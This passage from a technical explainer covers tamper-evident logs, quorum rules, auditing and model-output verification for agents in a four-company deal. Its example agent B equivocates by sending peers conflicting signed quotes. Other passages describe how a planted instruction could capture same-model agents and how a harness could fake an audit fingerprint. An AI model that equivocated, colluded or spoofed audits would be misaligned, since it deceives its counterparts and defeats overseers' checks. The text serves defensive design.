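Asking five different peers once is better than asking three peers twice. If there are only four conspirators, any group of five must include someone honest, while two random rounds of three may reach the same conspirators both times. Later rounds are still necessary because the operator could fork the log after the first round. In the four-company deal, A has only three peers and should ask all of them and the auditor.

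### When every message passes through the operator

The calculation also assumes that the agent hears from the peers it chose. If the operator's server carries all the messages, no number of rounds will help:

```
A, C  <--->  operator's server  <--->  D, auditor
 R8                                       R8′
```

The operator controls every connection between the two sides (a *cut*, in network theory). When A sends R8 to D, the operator can replace it with R8′, and D will wrongly conclude that it and A agree. A hosting company that ran all four agents could do the same, even if someone else ran the log.

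Chuat and colleagues consider a government that puts a whole country behind such a cut. They expect a single traveller could expose it by taking a device abroad and connecting to an honest server that gossips. An agent doesn't travel, so its company has to give it a second connection that the operator doesn't control.

Signing the gossip stops the operator from altering it, but only if A and D have each other's real keys. Kucherenko and colleagues study messaging apps in which the server also distributes the keys. When a user loses a phone and needs a new key, the server can give everyone else a false key for that user and give the user false keys for everyone else. It can then write both sides of all that user's conversations. The researchers argue that no protocol can prevent this if users replace their keys and never communicate outside the server.

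Their protocol, Fortress, gets by with very little outside contact because it uses the users' *social graph*, the network of who has whom as a contact:

1. In each round, the server sends every user a signed digest (a short commitment, like a Merkle root) of the key directory, along with the data on which everyone should agree.
2. Each user signs the digest and asks the server to forward it to the user's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts.
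3. The recipients compare it with their own. Two digests that the server signed for the same round, with different contents, are a proof of misbehaviour.
4. A user with a new key reaches one contact outside the system, for example by scanning a code in person. The user's other contacts normally accept the key only after more than half of that user's contacts have confirmed it.
5. If an expected message is missing, or too many keys lack confirmation, the user calls a contact directly.

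Kucherenko and colleagues require a majority in step 4 because, if a single endorsement were enough, one stolen key would let the server vouch for a false key, use that key to vouch for another, and continue through the network. They prove that, with the majority rule, within about four rounds either all users hold the same data or someone has a proof against the server.

Fortress also improves on the weak evidence from a bad consistency proof. The server signs its whole reply, including the inclusion proofs for the keys, so an invalid inclusion proof counts as proof of misbehaviour. The operator of an agent log could sign its replies the same way.

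Fortress assumes that all users are always online, start with correct keys, have the same number of contacts and never change those contacts. At most one user in any neighbourhood may be compromised, and that user's device must keep following the protocol even after the attacker has copied its key. Fortress also assumes honest users and a dishonest server, so it offers no guarantee against B conspiring with the operator. The researchers say that it is not ready to deploy. The four companies would find it simpler to exchange keys in person when they sign the contract and to keep one channel that the operator does not run.

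### Witnesses that countersign checkpoints

Gossip finds a fork after A has relied on the false log. With *witness cosigning*, A refuses any checkpoint that lacks countersignatures from enough witnesses. In an earlier protocol called CoSi, Syta and colleagues had a large group of witnesses work together to produce one joint signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified this so that witnesses never have to talk to each other:

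1. The operator sends a new checkpoint to every witness.
2. Each witness checks the operator's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it has stored.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the new one.
4. If the proof verifies, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If it fails, the witness can send both checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor.
5. A reader asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints, which they sign, and accepts one only if enough witnesses have signed it.

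An honest witness that has stored R8 will not countersign R8′ if the operator later offers it, because no consistency proof can link the two. A and the auditor are safe if they choose from the same list of witnesses and require enough signatures that any two sets of signers must have an honest witness in common. If they trusted entirely separate groups, the operator could show a different log to each group.

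Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the protocol with a delay of 100 milliseconds on every message. Readers obtained an agreed checkpoint in about 0.2 seconds. Getting a new checkpoint accepted took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in two of the three settings and about 3 seconds in the third, which had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest and the rest often offline. This time was nearly all network delay, since checking a consistency proof took only about 6 microseconds. An agent could wait half a second before a payment, but probably not before every message.

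In the version now in use, readers don't need to contact witnesses. C2SP, a project that maintains shared specifications for cryptographic software, has the operator collect the countersignatures and attach them to the checkpoint. A can then verify the checkpoint, the countersignatures and an inclusion proof offline. This also defeats the network cut, because the operator can't forge a witness's signature even if it controls every message that A receives.

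Sigsum, a log for signed checksums of software and other files, works this way. According to a talk at FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers, Sigsum's proofs of logging include the countersignatures, and users can decide which ones to require.

The specifications are still changing. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, one of the C2SP documents, now lets witnesses countersign parts of a log as well as whole checkpoints, and defines two types of signature. C2SP's checkpoint format now recommends ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA. Five of these signatures would add about 12 kilobytes to every proof that an agent stores or sends.

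Countersignatures do not guarantee that a reader has the latest checkpoint. Design notes from Sigsum (2021) describe an attack in which the operator withholds newer checkpoints from a reader without forking the log. In the deal, the operator could keep giving the auditor a genuine, countersigned checkpoint for three entries while A and the others receive one for eight entries. B could then log a false entry that the others accept and the auditor never sees. Every signature is valid and all the checkpoints are consistent with each other, so nobody can prove afterwards that the operator or a witness misbehaved.

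To fix this, witnesses can add the time to each countersignature. If the auditor rejects any checkpoint whose countersignatures are older than a set limit, such as one minute, the operator must either reveal the new entries or visibly fail to supply a fresh checkpoint. The auditor can also ask the witnesses directly for the latest checkpoint they have signed.

### Telling a permitted branch from a fork

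Some records branch for legitimate reasons. A chatbot user can edit an old question or ask for a new answer, which leaves two continuations of the same conversation. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a record system for such conversations that must allow these branches while catching a provider that shows different histories on a user's phone and laptop.

VCT does this with three levels of hashes. Each question and its answer form one link in a hash chain, and a regenerated answer starts a new chain from the same point. The ends of all the chains in a conversation go into a Merkle tree, and the roots for all the user's conversations go into a second Merkle tree. The user and the provider both sign the second tree's root, which covers the whole account.

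A permitted branch therefore adds a leaf under a single account root, whereas a fork produces two account roots. Ordinary consistency proofs would not work here because adding a message replaces the leaf at the end of a chain, so the old leaf is no longer in the tree. The provider must instead prove that each change follows the rules for its type. For example, when a user deletes a conversation, the provider replaces the conversation's root with a hash of the old root, the time and a deletion label, which preserves evidence that the conversation existed.

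To look for a fork, the user's devices synchronise with the provider and pause all conversations. They then exchange their signed account roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the devices keep both as evidence. In tests of a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage for a record with 21 kilobytes of text.

The published procedure for a court or auditor to check this evidence is too weak. It only verifies the signatures and confirms that the two roots differ. An account root changes with every message, so an honest provider's roots from Monday and Tuesday would also pass as evidence of a fork. The devices avoid this mistake by synchronising and pausing before they compare roots, but an outsider can't tell whether they did. A dishonest user could therefore frame the provider with two genuine roots. To prevent this, the provider could number each comparison and sign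 only one account root for it. Two different signed roots with the same number would then be valid evidence of a fork.

Harnesses also retry requests and discard drafts, so a log of agents' actions needs to distinguish these from equivocation. If B's model drafts a quote of 1,100 and replaces it with 900 before sending anything, B has not equivocated. The log could keep both drafts as branches and record the quote B sent in a separate entry.

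### An agent that tells two peers different things

B can deceive its peers without the operator's help. Suppose B sends A a signed quote of 900 and tells D, in another signed message, that it quoted A 1,100. If neither message is logged, comparing the operator's checkpoints would not reveal the conflict, because every reader can have the same checkpoint.

A and D could compare the messages themselves, but two different prices do not always contradict each other, and B might claim that it changed its offer between messages. The companies can remove this excuse by requiring B to put all its signed messages in one numbered sequence, where each message includes the hash of the one before it.

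| B's options | Message to A | Message to D | What A and D find when they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same number twice | No. 2: "I quote 900" | No. 2: "I quoted A 1,100" | Two signed messages with the same number, which is a proof of misbehaviour |
| Use two numbers | No. 2: "I quote 900" | No. 3: "I quoted A 1,100" | No. 3 contains the hash of no. 2, so B's own record includes the quote that contradicts it |

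In the second case, D also notices the missing number and can ask for message 2 before A says anything. If B needs to keep its messages to A private, it can add a random value to each one and give D only the hashes. D can then check the sequence without reading the messages.

A draft that the IETF (2026) published in August describes a similar arrangement. Each producer keeps its own log and signs its checkpoints, and a witness compares every new checkpoint with the earlier ones from the same log. The draft identifies a log by its producer and a log identifier, so B could avoid detection by opening a second log under another identifier and using one for A and the other for D. The companies' agreement should therefore allow each agent only one sequence for the deal and treat a signed message outside it as a breach.

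A and D still have to compare what they received. The easiest way is for B to post the latest number and hash from its sequence to the shared log, where both can check them against their own messages. An operator that conspires with B could fork the shared log and show A and D different hashes, so this method needs witnesses too.

With both protections in place, the fork at the start of this example would leave separate proofs against the operator and B. The operator signed both R8 and R8′, which have the same size, and B signed two versions of entry 2 with the same number in B's sequence.

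## How many dishonest participants each guarantee tolerates

If B signs two versions of its quote and A obtains both, A has proof against B, no matter how many other parties lied. The number of liars matters more when the companies want every honest party to accept the same log before anyone acts on it.

### Detecting a lie and agreeing on one log

Detection needs very few honest parties. One reader with an old checkpoint can expose a rewritten entry, and two honest readers who can reach each other directly can expose a fork, even if everyone else is conspiring. PeerReview, a system for auditing each participant's log, needs only one honest auditor per participant. But C may have paid before any of them finds the lie.

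Agreement is harder to guarantee than fork detection. Suppose the four companies drop the single operator and each keep a copy of the log. The honest companies must all accept the same entry at every position, and they must be able to keep adding entries while a dishonest company lies or refuses to answer. Among ten parties, two honest ones can be enough to expose a fork, but agreement over the internet normally requires seven honest ones.

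### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes agreement as a military problem. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Now let B be the commander, B's price be the order, and A and D be the lieutenants. The messages are unsigned, so D can lie about what B told it. B tells A 900, but D tells A that B said 1,100. Either B gave them different prices or D is lying.

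| Who is lying | What B said | What A has to do |
|---|---|---|
| D | 900 to both | Use 900, because B is honest |
| B | 900 to A and 1,100 to D | Use the same price as D |

A receives identical messages in both cases, so it has to use 900 in both. By the same reasoning, if D hears 1,100 from B, it has to use 1,100 whatever A says. When B is the liar, A and D are both honest but end up with different prices, and no method for three parties avoids this.

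Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups. Suppose a method allowed nine parties to tolerate three liars. Three generals could each act as three of the nine parties, so a single traitor would control only three. The method would then solve the problem for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating *f* liars therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 parties. The same limit applies to approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time to within ten minutes.

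Adding a fourth party, C, solves the problem. A, C and D each tell the other two what price they heard from B. If D is the only liar, A hears 900 from B, 900 from C and some other number from D, so it accepts the majority price, 900. If B is the liar and gave each of them a different price, A, C and D all end up with the same three numbers and can apply a shared rule, such as taking the middle one.

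Signatures make the problem easier, because D can't claim that B quoted 1,100 without showing B's signature on that price. Lamport and colleagues gave a method that uses signed messages and works with any number of traitors. Each lieutenant signs the order and passes it on, so if the commander signed two orders, every loyal lieutenant sees both and applies the same rule to choose between them. The method assumes that a party can tell when someone has failed to send a message, but on the internet a silent party may only be slow.

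### Quorums that share an honest member

In an *asynchronous* network, messages have no maximum delay. A log can still commit entries by collecting signatures from a *quorum*, a fixed number *q* of its *n* members. If up to *f* members are dishonest, *q* must meet two conditions.

1. It can be at most *n* − *f*. The dishonest members may never sign, and the others can't tell whether they are refusing or just slow.
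2. Any two quorums must have an honest member in common. Two quorums have 2*q* places between them and only *n* members to fill them, so they share at least 2*q* − *n* members. This number must be greater than *f*.

An honest member signs only one entry per position, so under the second condition two conflicting entries can't both get a quorum. Putting the largest allowed *q* into that condition gives:

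`2(n − f) − n > f, so n > 3f`

The smallest group that can tolerate *f* liars therefore has 3*f* + 1 members, as in the generals problem, but here signatures don't lower that number. Bracha and Toueg (1985) showed in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* that any protocol in such a network needs more than two-thirds of the members to be correct. If members can crash but never lie, a correct majority is enough.

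A log with four members tolerates one dishonest member. It requires three signatures per entry, and any two sets of three signers share at least two members. A log with ten members tolerates three dishonest members. It requires seven signatures per entry, and any two sets of seven signers share at least four members. If four of the ten were dishonest, the log could require only six signatures, and two sets of six signers might share only two members, both dishonest.

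Descriptions of these protocols often give the quorum as 2*f* + 1, which is safe only when *n* is exactly 3*f* + 1. Under that rule, ten members who expect at most two liars would need only five signatures, and two sets of five might have no members in common. The overlap formula gives the correct quorum of seven.

The same formula works for witnesses who countersign checkpoints. This table shows the options for seven witnesses.

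| Signatures required | Witnesses shared by any two sets | Dishonest witnesses tolerated without a fork | Silent witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

With a threshold of five, three dishonest witnesses are enough to fork the log. The operator shows R8 to two of the honest witnesses and R8′ to the other two. The three dishonest ones sign both, so each version has five signatures. A threshold of six would prevent this, but then any two witnesses could stop the log by refusing to sign.

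A dishonest operator can also stop the log without help from any witness. If all seven witnesses are honest and the operator sends R8 to three of them and R8′ to the other four, neither version gets five signatures. Readers are safe from the fork, but the log can't continue unless the companies have a way to replace the operator.

### Committing one entry to a replicated log

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol, usually called PBFT, that can do this. Each member runs a *replica*, its own copy of the log. One replica, the *primary*, proposes a position for each entry, and the others can replace it if it appears to have failed.

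Suppose that the four companies each run a replica, so the log tolerates one dishonest company, and D's replica is the primary. A's acceptance would enter the log like this:

1. A sends its signed acceptance to D's replica.
2. D's replica proposes position 3 for it and sends the others a signed message with the position and the entry's hash. Castro and Liskov call this message a *pre-prepare*.
3. The other replicas check the signatures and make sure they have not already accepted a different entry from D for position 3. Each then sends a signed *prepare* message to everyone. A replica is ready for the next step when it has D's proposal and two matching prepares, which means that three of the four replicas support the entry.
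4. Each ready replica sends everyone a signed *commit* message. It treats the entry as final once it has three matching commits, including its own.
5. The replicas report the result to A, which waits for two matching replies. At most one replica is dishonest, so at least one of those replies is reliable.

If D proposes to A and C that A's acceptance go in position 3, but proposes to B that B's price rise go there, the acceptance can get support from A, C and D. The price rise can get support only from B and D, one fewer than it needs.

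The commit step protects the decision if D fails partway through. After step 3, one replica might have evidence that the acceptance has enough support while the others do not. A new primary could then assign position 3 to another entry. Three commits show that enough replicas have the evidence to carry the decision over to the new primary.

PBFT will not commit two entries at one position, however slow the network is, but it needs some limit on delays to make progress. *Partial synchrony* is a common assumption of this kind. According to *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, it can mean that a maximum delay exists but is not known in advance, or that a known maximum applies only after some unknown time. Replication can add little overhead, as Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT that ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas.

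PBFT gives the companies a single order, but that order may be unfair. If D favours B, it can propose the price rise for position 3 and the acceptance for position 4. The other replicas would have no reason to reject this order unless the price rise cited the acceptance's hash. The entries can also be false. Castro and Liskov note that a dishonest user of their file system could still write garbage to a shared file.

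A valid set of signatures does not guarantee a sound decision. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this problem in their own protocol, in which agents vote on whether the evidence supports a claim. Suppose eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". Two dishonest agents, a number the protocol is meant to tolerate, then vote for "support". This ties the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule selects "support". The result has the five signatures it needs, three from honest agents and two from dishonest ones. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by committing a result only if it leads by at least one vote.

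### A replicated audit log with up to 100 members

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested the quorum rule on an audit log that records changes in what each robot in a group is allowed to do. Every member keeps a copy of the log and signs at most one hash per position, and an entry becomes final when a quorum has signed it.

In simulations of groups of three sizes, a member signed two different entries for the same position in 50 trials per size. Every honest member detected the conflict in every trial, and no conflicting entry was committed. The members were also run as separate programs on one computer, communicating over ordinary network connections.

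| Members | Liars tolerated | Signatures required | Median time to commit, simulated | Median time to commit, separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 50 | 16 | 34 | 10.7 ms | 30.1 ms |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 17.0 ms | 110.4 ms |

Even the longest of these times would hardly delay an agent, but commits would take longer if the members were in different cities, because each commit needs two rounds of messages.

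The perfect detection record follows from quorum overlap, so the trials mostly show that the program implements the rule correctly. The run with separate programs included only one member that signed conflicting entries, although a group of 100 should withstand 33 such members. In another test, the proposer asked every honest member to sign two conflicting hashes for one position, and each signed the first and refused the second.

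Qin and colleagues also assume reliable broadcast, meaning that if one honest member receives a message, all of them eventually receive the same one. Reliable broadcast with *f* dishonest members itself requires 3*f* + 1 members, so the experiment leaves out part of the problem. Members also keep the list of what they have signed only in temporary memory. An honest member that crashes and restarts could therefore sign a second entry for the same position, which would look like deliberate equivocation. A real log should save each signature to disk before sending it.

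### Hardware that prevents equivocation

The 3*f* + 1 limit exists largely because dishonest participants can send conflicting messages to different members. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) points out that an honest majority is enough if everyone hears every message, for example over a shared broadcast channel.

Trusted hardware can have a similar effect over an ordinary network. A2M gives each machine a small trusted memory where it can add entries but not replace them. A later design, TrInc, needs only a key and a counter that never goes down. The hardware certifies at most one message per counter value, so B could not produce two different certified messages numbered 2.

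With such hardware, even a liar can't support two entries for one position, so any two quorums need to share only one member, honest or not. This means 2*q* − *n* must be at least 1. With *q* = *n* − *f*, that gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, so three members could tolerate one liar, and seven could tolerate three.

*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proves that preventing equivocation does not lower the limit by itself. In the three-party example, D can tell everyone the same lie, that B quoted 1,100. D has not equivocated, so its hardware does not block the message. To stop this, A needs *transferable authentication*, which lets D pass on B's message with proof that it came from B. Ordinary digital signatures provide this. The paper also shows that signatures without the hardware leave the limit at 3*f* + 1 in an asynchronous network.

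| Conditions | Members needed for *f* liars | For one liar | For three liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known maximum delay, no signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Known maximum delay, signatures | *f* + 2 | 3 | 5 |
| No maximum delay, signatures only | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| No maximum delay, anti-equivocation hardware only | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| No maximum delay, both | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 7 |

The *f* + 2 in the second row is just the smallest group size for which the problem is meaningful, because any smaller group has at most one honest member.

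*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts both protections on a network card. For each outgoing message, the card raises a counter and computes an authentication code from the message, the counter and the card's identity, using a secret key that the host computer can't read. The receiving card recomputes the code and checks that the counter has the next expected value. This design was three to five times faster than a software network stack inside the secure areas of ordinary processors.

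Such a card keeps a separate counter for each session, so if B had one session with A and another with D, it could send each of them a different message with the same number. The four companies would therefore have to keep all of B's messages about the deal in one session. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the physical card are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable if the threat is an intruder who has taken over the computer, but less so if the threat is B's company, which has the card in its own building.

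The smaller group also depends more on the cards being secure. Suppose three members need two signatures per entry, and B extracts the key from its card. B can then sign one entry with A and a conflicting one with C, and both entries will have a quorum. With four members and a quorum of three, B could not do this alone.

### When agents fail together

All of these limits take *f* as given, but ten agents may amount to far fewer than ten independent participants. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. For this to hold under attack, they say, each replica should run different software on a different operating system, with its own administrator and password. A 2020 blog commentary with the same title as their paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, warns that even separately written programs may not be enough, because developers often make similar mistakes.

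Agents often share a model, instructions, a harness or a vendor. A planted instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, and a vendor's faulty update can reach every customer on the same day.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

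Models from different companies may not be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree anyway. They too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even between models from different developers. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy explained only part of this. An agent that reviews another's payments could be lenient for the same reason.

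The pattern continues in newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how similar two models are by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions, because texts with patterns in common compress better together than separately. The score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so choosing dissimilar models might roughly halve the excess overlap but would not remove it. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared mistakes in this way. They tested only pairs of models without harnesses, and did not test whether a group chosen by their method is more reliable.

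Shared mistakes can make voting worse than asking one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Models' confidence may not help identify shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, but it covered only 46 questions, and the amount of overlap was not statistically significant.

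These shared mistakes are not evidence of conspiracy. The models answered test questions separately, without exchanging messages, and had nothing to gain from agreeing. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook would also make the same mistakes. Low overlap would not rule out conspiracy either, because agents with very different weaknesses could still agree to cheat.

The quorum formula, however, depends only on how many members break the rules, whatever their reasons. If a shared bug makes four of ten members sign conflicting entries, a fork becomes possible, just as it would if they had conspired. If an ordinary program, rather than the model, checks each entry's position and signs it, a model that misreads a contract can't make the program sign conflicting entries. The error rates matter more when members have to use judgement, for example to decide whether a payment is legitimate.

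### Ten agents, seven on one model

Suppose ten agents keep a replicated log, and each agent's model decides whether to sign an entry. The log tolerates three dishonest agents and requires seven signatures per entry. If seven of the agents run on the same model, one planted instruction that works on that model could give an attacker all seven signatures, and the other three agents couldn't block the entry even if they were all honest.

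As an illustration, if each of the seven agents had a 5% chance of failing during a deal and the failures were independent, the probability that more than three would fail is about 0.1%. If all seven always failed together, the probability would be 5%, about fifty times higher. Real copies of a model would fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and inputs differ.

One answer is to apply the limit to groups of agents. If the log tolerates three dishonest agents out of ten, no more than three should share a model family, operator, hosting firm or harness. That requires at least four of each. Four companies that run their own replicas but all use the same model meet this requirement for operators but not for model families. Even when every group is within the limit, two failures at once may exceed it, such as a fault in a model used by three agents and a dishonest operator that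 runs two others.

If the companies can't change the models, they could give each model family one vote. In the example, the seven agents would share one vote, and the other three would have one each, provided they use three different models. The log would then need three of the four votes and tolerate the failure of any one family, including the large one. But two dishonest agents among the other three could now break it, which they could not do when all ten agents had a vote. This arrangement makes sense if the companies are more worried about a fault in the common model than about two of the other three agents conspiring.

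A simpler way to protect the log from forks is to use witnesses that aren't agents, since a witness's checks don't need a language model. If seven outside organisations act as witnesses and readers require signatures from five of them, the log can't fork even if all ten agents fail together. The agents could still fill it with false entries.

The witnesses have to be independent of each other too. With a threshold of five, no more than two should share an administrator, hosting firm or software. If one administrator ran three of them, a single stolen password could give a dishonest operator control of enough witnesses to fork the log.

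## Auditing the entries and deciding which agent is at fault

Witnesses can stop a log from forking without reading its entries. But to find out that D never shipped the goods or that C paid twice, an auditor has to read them and compare them with what the agents should have done. The auditor also needs evidence that others can check, because the accusation itself may be false.

### PeerReview, step by step

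Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe an auditing system for computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each participant keeps its own log, and several others audit it. (PeerReview calls these auditors witnesses, but they read and judge the entries.) If the four companies used it, auditors would check B's quote to A like this:

1. B logs the quote as a sent message. It attaches a signed commitment, which works like a checkpoint of B's own log up to that entry.
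2. A checks the commitment, logs it with the message, and returns an acknowledgement containing a commitment to A's own log. A can't log a quote that B never sent, because it would lack B's commitment.
3. A forwards B's commitment to B's auditors.
4. From time to time, each auditor asks B for every entry between the oldest and newest commitments it holds. If B keeps one log, these entries form a hash chain that matches all the commitments in between. If B keeps one log for A and another for D, it can't produce such a chain.
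5. The auditor takes a trusted copy of B's software, called the reference implementation, and starts it from a saved state. It feeds in the inputs from B's log and compares the outputs with those B logged. Any difference is proof of misbehaviour, and others can repeat the replay.
6. If B ignores a message or a request for entries, the sender gives it to B's auditors. They pass it on to B and suspect B until it answers.

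Suppose B has ten boxes in stock and promises five to A and eight to D. Each promise looks fine to the agent that receives it. But B's log has to contain both, and the reference software would not have made the later one.

The auditors also collect the commitments that B received from other participants and send them to those participants' auditors. Otherwise, B could protect a dishonest partner by accepting its improper messages and not reporting them.

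### Exposed or merely suspected

PeerReview *exposes* a participant when there is proof against it, and *suspects* one that has not answered. Exposure is permanent, even if the participant later deletes its old entries, but suspicion ends as soon as the participant answers.

Haeberlen and colleagues give two guarantees. First, if misbehaviour affects an honest participant, even indirectly, all honest participants eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the parties involved in it. Second, honest participants never expose or permanently suspect another honest participant.

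Detection is guaranteed only if each participant, or at least one of its auditors, is honest. If B and all its auditors are dishonest, they can hide B's faults. They still can't frame A, because everyone else checks the proof before accepting an accusation.

The number of auditors each participant needs depends on how many participants may be dishonest. If up to 100 of 1,000 may be dishonest, a participant needs 100 auditors to guarantee that at least one is honest. But if nine auditors are chosen at random, the chance that all nine are dishonest is only about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Across all 1,000 participants, the chance that any has nine dishonest auditors is about one in a million.

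Auditing added a lot of overhead in the tests. On a file server, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request, which would hardly matter to an agent. But when each server also audited two others, it could handle only about a third as many requests, unless it postponed the audits to quieter periods. In an email system with five auditors per participant, average network traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email system could grow to about 130 participants if every fault had to be detected, or to more than 10,000 if a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault was acceptable.

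Giantsidi and colleagues have since built a version of PeerReview on their trusted network cards. Their card-based systems achieved up to six times the throughput of versions that used the secure areas of ordinary processors.

PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected someone honest, so it can't stop C's second payment either.

### Which faults an audit can detect

Two years later, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked which faults any such system could detect. They assumed that participants sign their messages, that messages may take any length of time to arrive, and that signed messages are the only evidence. They divided all faults into four classes and proved that only two are detectable.

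| Class | Example | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: an agent sends messages that no honest agent would send | B signs two different messages numbered 2 | Yes, with proof |
| Omission: an agent doesn't send a required message | B never acknowledges A's acceptance | Yes, but only as a suspicion |
| Ambiguous: someone is at fault, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is the accused | A receives an impossible total that any of three agents could have caused | Not for one particular agent |
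| Non-observable: everything that honest agents saw fits a history without faults | B and C secretly exchange a payment | No |

In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's example of an ambiguous fault, two participants must each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which must add them and report the sum to a recipient. The third reports 23. At least one of the three has broken the rules, but the recipient can't tell which. If the third participant had to attach the two signed numbers, the recipient could see whether a number was too large or the sum was wrong. For the same reason, an agent that calculates an invoice should cite the messages it used.

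An omission can't be proved in this setting, because the missing message may still arrive. Detecting omissions also takes more messages for this reason. In a group of ten with up to five dishonest members, detecting commission faults takes up to 7 messages for each original message, and detecting omissions takes up to 19. If all honest members must also agree on whom they suspect, the number rises to 81. A contract can make silence easier to judge by setting a deadline, provided that the network reliably delivers messages before then.

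Auditors also have trouble checking what a participant reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. D's false shipment entry is the same kind of fault. A replay would accept "goods shipped" as an input, so the auditor needs a record from the carrier or the customer.

### Why replay is harder with a language model

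PeerReview works only if a participant's software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. An agent's harness can meet this condition if the auditor treats each of the model's replies as an input. Replaying only the harness would then show whether it changed a payment or dropped a tool call.

The model itself has no reference behaviour, because no trusted program defines the right price. B's model might reasonably quote 900 or 950. An auditor can run a second copy of the model to see what B's model would probably have written, but this doesn't establish the right price.

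Even the same model may give different answers to the same input. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a data centre, that order may depend on how many other requests the chip is processing. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the word it scored highest.

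PeerReview treats any difference between the original run and the replay as proof of a fault, so an honest agent could be found at fault because of a rounding error. Haeberlen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when PeerReview flagged programs whose timing bugs appeared in either the original run or the replay, but not both. They considered this useful for finding bugs, but it would be a false accusation in an audit meant to decide which agent is at fault.

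### Checking which model wrote a reply

Special software can remove most of this variation if the auditor uses the same hardware and model software as the agent. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test, Token-DiFR, for cases where these differ. It uses the way models choose tokens, which are words or parts of words:

1. The model gives every possible next token a score.
2. The software adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random amounts come from a starting number called a seed, which the auditor also knows.
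3. The auditor runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and adds the same random amounts. This is faster than writing the text again, because the model can process many tokens at once.
4. If the auditor's copy picks the same token, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the difference between the highest total and the total for the token in the record.

Suppose the record contains "1,100" with a total of 14.19, but the auditor's copy selects "900" with a total of 14.20. Rounding could easily explain the difference. If "1,100" had a total of only 6, the entry would be much more suspicious.

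In tests with three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the declared model had written the text. Averages over 300 tokens were enough to identify, almost without error, a model that had been compressed to save money. Detecting subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model running on different kinds of chips, the basic test could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting. Karvonen and colleagues note that a single token usually carries too little evidence for a decision, so the test is better suited to checking an agent's output over a whole day than to checking one disputed price.

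Other methods record a fingerprint of the calculations inside the model. TOPLOC saves the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer, and the auditor recomputes them. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a more compact fingerprint and can recognise a heavily compressed model from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint does not show that the model wrote the text, because B's harness could invent a reply, run the declared model over it and save the resulting fingerprint.

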